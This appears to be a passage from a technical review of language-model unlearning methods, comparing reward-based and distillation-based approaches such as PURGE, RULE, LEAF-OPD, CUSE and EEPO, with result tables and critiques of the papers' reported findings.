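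They also give a theoretical bound on the damage. If utility is a score between 0 and 1, its average on retained questions can change by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the unlearned model from the original. Their measured KL of 0.05 gives a maximum change of about 0.16. But their formula for the divergence applies to single tokens, while the bound requires the divergence over whole answers. If each token contributes 0.05, a 50-token answer has a divergence of 2.5, and the bound becomes 1.12, which is uninformative because the score can't change by more than 1. They also appear to have measured the divergence on the training questions about King, not on retained questions.

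### Would partial credit help?

A yes-or-no reward also gives no signal when every answer in a group fails. If the model avoids the listed terms in only 5% of its answers, about 66% of groups of eight will have a listed term in every answer. An answer with one listed term then gets the same reward as an answer with ten.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, July 2026) compares PURGE's reward with two graded ones. The first is an exponential reward, $e^{-m/\tau}$, where $m$ is the number of forbidden terms in the answer. With the paper's preferred $\tau$ of 0.5, one term reduces the reward from 1 to 0.14, and two reduce it to 0.02. The second reward also depends on which terms appear. It links terms with similar meanings in a network and uses PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to give more weight to terms closely connected to the person. Each term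 in an answer then lowers the reward by its weight.

The table gives the results for 20 people after 1,500 training steps with Phi-3 Mini.

| Reward | Fill-in-the-blank, person | Direct questions, person | Fill-in-the-blank, related | Direct questions, related | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.537 | 0.676 |
| Yes or no | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.458 | 0.504 | 0.683 |
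| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.474 | 0.495 | 0.682 |
| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.684 |

PageRank's main advantage is speed. It reduced the forget scores by 37% after 500 steps, while the yes-or-no reward took 1,500 steps to reach the same level. Its final lead is small compared with the variation between people. The exponential reward ended slightly worse than the yes-or-no reward on jailbreak questions and on both forget scores in the table, although the paper's abstract says that both graded rewards consistently do better.

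None of the rewards protected related knowledge well. The fill-in-the-blank score on related questions fell by 22% to 24%, which Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute to the training objective the rewards share. In the original PURGE experiments, the same score had risen slightly, from 0.498 to 0.513, but the models had also forgotten much less. Some of PURGE's good retention in those experiments may therefore reflect weak forgetting. The comparison is rough because the models' scores before unlearning also differ a lot between the studies.

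### Rewarding useful answers as well

Unlike PURGE, an earlier method called RULE also scores answers to questions the model should still answer. RULE first trains the model on refusals, then uses GRPO with two kinds of question. On forget questions, a refusal earns part of the reward. On "boundary" questions, which replace the forgotten subject with a related one, the model earns reward for not refusing and for matching the reference answer.

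*Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many questions soon stop contributing to training because all their answers get high rewards, while answers to other questions keep getting low ones. Its extension, ReRULE, stores low-scoring groups of answers and trains on them again later. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, this raised retained knowledge from 0.463 to 0.562 and left the two forget scores unchanged at 0.000 and 0.014. Replaying randomly chosen groups brought no improvement, so the gain came from replaying difficult cases.

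The three scores their table lists for the original model, including 0.552 for retained knowledge, match those for MUSE's *news* articles. Li and colleagues give 0.691 for retained knowledge on the books. ReRULE scored above 0.552 but 19% below 0.691. NPO with ordinary retain training scored 0.624 in the same experiments, and its forget scores were much closer to the retrained model's.

### LEAF-OPD: a teacher for every token

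A reward is one number for a whole answer. If the model writes "She mainly writes in English", a low reward lowers the probability of all five words, even though only "English" reveals the fact to be unlearned.

On-policy distillation gives more detailed guidance. The model being trained, called the student, generates an answer. At each position, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the student's answer so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

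In November 2026, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, applied this to unlearning. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction, $c$, that tells it to refuse requests for the forgotten information. The student never sees this instruction. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D\big(q(\cdot\mid c,x,y^{<i}),\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{<i})\big)\right]$$

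where $D$ is the KL divergence in either direction. On retained questions, the same loss applies but the teacher gets no extra instruction, so the student learns to keep answering normally.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly the student learns a new response. Take the five-token example again, and suppose that token E begins a refusal, which the student almost never gives but the instructed teacher strongly prefers. If training can adjust each logit separately, one step with $\eta=1$ makes these changes:

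| Token | Student | Teacher | Logit change, forward KL | Logit change, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| E (refusal) | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.88 | +0.13 |

With forward KL, the change is $\eta(q_v-p_v)$, so every token moves directly towards the teacher's probability. This is BS-T's formula with the sign reversed and the teacher's distribution in place of the forget target. With reverse KL, the student's probability multiplies each change, so a response that the student rarely gives gains probability slowly. Both versions stop changing the student when its distribution matches the teacher's.

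This only helps if the teacher still lowers the probability of leaking tokens after a leak has begun. When Pang and colleagues asked an instructed teacher where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, it refused. But when they gave it a leaking answer one token at a time, the instruction strongly lowered the probability of only the first token and had little effect on most of the rest.

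They measure this by how much the instruction lowers the log-probability of each token in a leaking answer. A good teacher must lower it by more than 1 on average, both over the whole answer and over its second half, which cuts a typical token's probability by a factor of at least 2.7. If a teacher falls short, they briefly train it on example refusals, and the student starts from this improved copy.

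The next table gives results on the 1% split of TOFU. Each cell lists the result for Llama 2 7B first, then Qwen3 8B. The last two columns measure how much of the reference answer the model reproduces.

| Method | Forget Quality | Model Utility | Forgotten answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.624 / 0.635 | 0.985 / 0.933 | 0.982 / 0.914 |
| Retrained model | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.627 / 0.647 | 0.408 / 0.386 | 0.983 / 0.897 |
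| GradDiff | 0.007 / 0.054 | 0.600 / 0.474 | 0.487 / 0.549 | 0.918 / 0.578 |
| LEAF-OPD | 0.014 / 0.097 | 0.689 / 0.642 | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.938 / 0.676 |

LEAF-OPD almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the forgotten answers. The model reproduces much less of them than a retrained model does, because it refuses to answer, and a refusal shares almost no words with the reference answer. For Llama, Forget Quality is still below the 0.05 threshold for meaningful forgetting. For Qwen, Model Utility barely changed, but the score on retained answers fell by 26%.

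Pang and colleagues call this Forget Quality the best of the methods they evaluated, but their TOFU table leaves out RULE. In the ReRULE paper, which has the same lead author and the same baseline results for Llama, RULE reached 0.165.

On RWKU, the comparison does include RULE. These scores are for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Related questions (higher is better) |
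|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| GradDiff | 68.8 | 81.4 |
| NPO with retain training | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 74.1 |
| LEAF-OPD | 16.0 | 77.1 |

LEAF-OPD forgot more than RULE and ReRULE and kept slightly more related knowledge. Its training data may explain part of this lead, because Pang and colleagues had another language model write new forget and retain data. The baseline scores are identical to those in the ReRULE paper, so the baselines probably used older data.

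On MUSE's real news articles, which were much harder, LEAF-OPD reduced retained knowledge from 0.552 to 0.325, a loss of 41%. Pang and colleagues rank it first for retention, but only among methods whose forget scores are no higher than the retrained model's.

LEAF-OPD needs only one sampled answer per question, while GRPO needs a whole group. Training Qwen3 8B took 20 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for methods that don't sample.

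### CUSE: do fixed answers miss new leaks?

Ding, Wu and colleagues argue in *CUSE* (October 2026) that forget answers chosen before training may miss new ways the model could reveal the secret as it changes. Their method applies on-policy distillation to models that read both images and text. Such a model might have to stop naming the person in a photograph but still describe their coat.

CUSE also gives more weight to the words that reveal the secret. It replaces the face and name in the input with someone else's and measures how much less likely each word of the student's answer becomes under the original model. The words that depend most on the person's identity get up to three times the weight of the others.

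Both ideas were tested with LLaVA 1.5 7B on a benchmark of invented people. One variant trains on fixed answers, and another weights all words equally.

| Version | Forget questions, accuracy | Forget questions, word overlap | Retained questions, accuracy | Retained questions, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2% | 0.645 | 60.7% | 0.584 |
| Fixed answers | 57.0% | 0.372 | 60.3% | 0.539 |
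| Fresh answers, equal weights | 24.0% | 0.192 | 59.7% | 0.548 |
| Full CUSE | 11.2% | 0.129 | 60.5% | 0.554 |

With fixed answers, the model learned to use different wording but could still identify nearly as many correct answers as before. Answers sampled during training made forgetting far more effective, with little difference in retention. This supports sampling during training, but it doesn't show that new leaks caused the difference, because fixed answers may be too unlike the student's own text. Ding and colleagues could test the new-leak explanation directly by counting the leaks that appear during training but were absent from the original model's samples.

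### EEPO: forgetting for a single round

Temporary unlearning can also help a model find better answers. In mathematical reasoning, GRPO tends to keep rewarding one kind of solution until the model stops producing others. EEPO counters this by sampling half of the solutions, suppressing them in a temporary copy of the model, and sampling the other half from that copy. GRPO then trains the main model on both halves, rewarding correct final answers.

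The suppression has four limits, each of which protects something different:

- **It happens only when entropy is low.** EEPO averages the entropy of the model's predictions over the last three steps and acts if this falls below 0.3. A model that is still trying varied solutions can continue undisturbed.
- **It mainly affects likely tokens.** EEPO uses the same loss as unlikelihood training, so words that are already unlikely, which an alternative solution may need, stay available.
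- **It takes only one step.** The altered copy must still write sensible solutions. In the experiments, the average reward and the length of the solutions stayed close to those under ordinary GRPO.
- **It changes only the sampling copy.** This keeps damage from building up in the main model.

*EEPO* reports higher average accuracy than GRPO for all four models tested. The average rose from 21.0% to 26.1% with Qwen2.5 3B and from 40.6% to 44.7% with Qwen3 14B. For Qwen2.5 3B, nearly three quarters of the gain came from one test, AMC 2023, which appears to have only 40 questions. The paper reports no experiment that removes the limits one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown.

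### What gives training a direction?

A word list such as PURGE's rules out certain answers but doesn't specify a replacement. The model becomes more likely to give whichever of its sampled answers pass the check, and these may be false. RULE makes the desired replacement clearer by rewarding refusals. LEAF-OPD's teacher provides a more detailed target by specifying a probability for every possible next token. In EEPO, the temporary update only shifts sampling towards different solutions, and the reward for correct answers determines which of these the model learns.

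Good guidance on forget questions does not by itself protect the rest of the model. Pang and colleagues tested this by running LEAF-OPD without its retain loss. With Qwen3 8B, Model Utility fell from 0.642 to 0.017, and the score on retained answers fell from 0.676 to 0.005. With Llama 2, the score on retained answers fell from 0.938 to 0.738. The teacher was just as good as before, but the student had no examples of questions to answer normally and probably learned to refuse almost everything.

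ReRULE used the same reward as RULE, so its results on the Harry Potter books also suggest that the choice of training examples affects retention. Every version of CUSE had a retain loss, and retention was almost the same whether the forget answers were fixed or freshly sampled.

EEPO's evidence is weaker on this point. The main model still learns from the altered copy's solutions, and the tests covered only mathematics, so they can't show whether other abilities suffered.

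It is still unclear whether a teacher protects retained abilities better than a reward does, because LEAF-OPD and RULE probably used different training data on RWKU. A fair test would be to train separate copies of one model on the same forget and retain questions, one with BS-S, one with a reward and one with a teacher, and compare retention at equal levels of forgetting.
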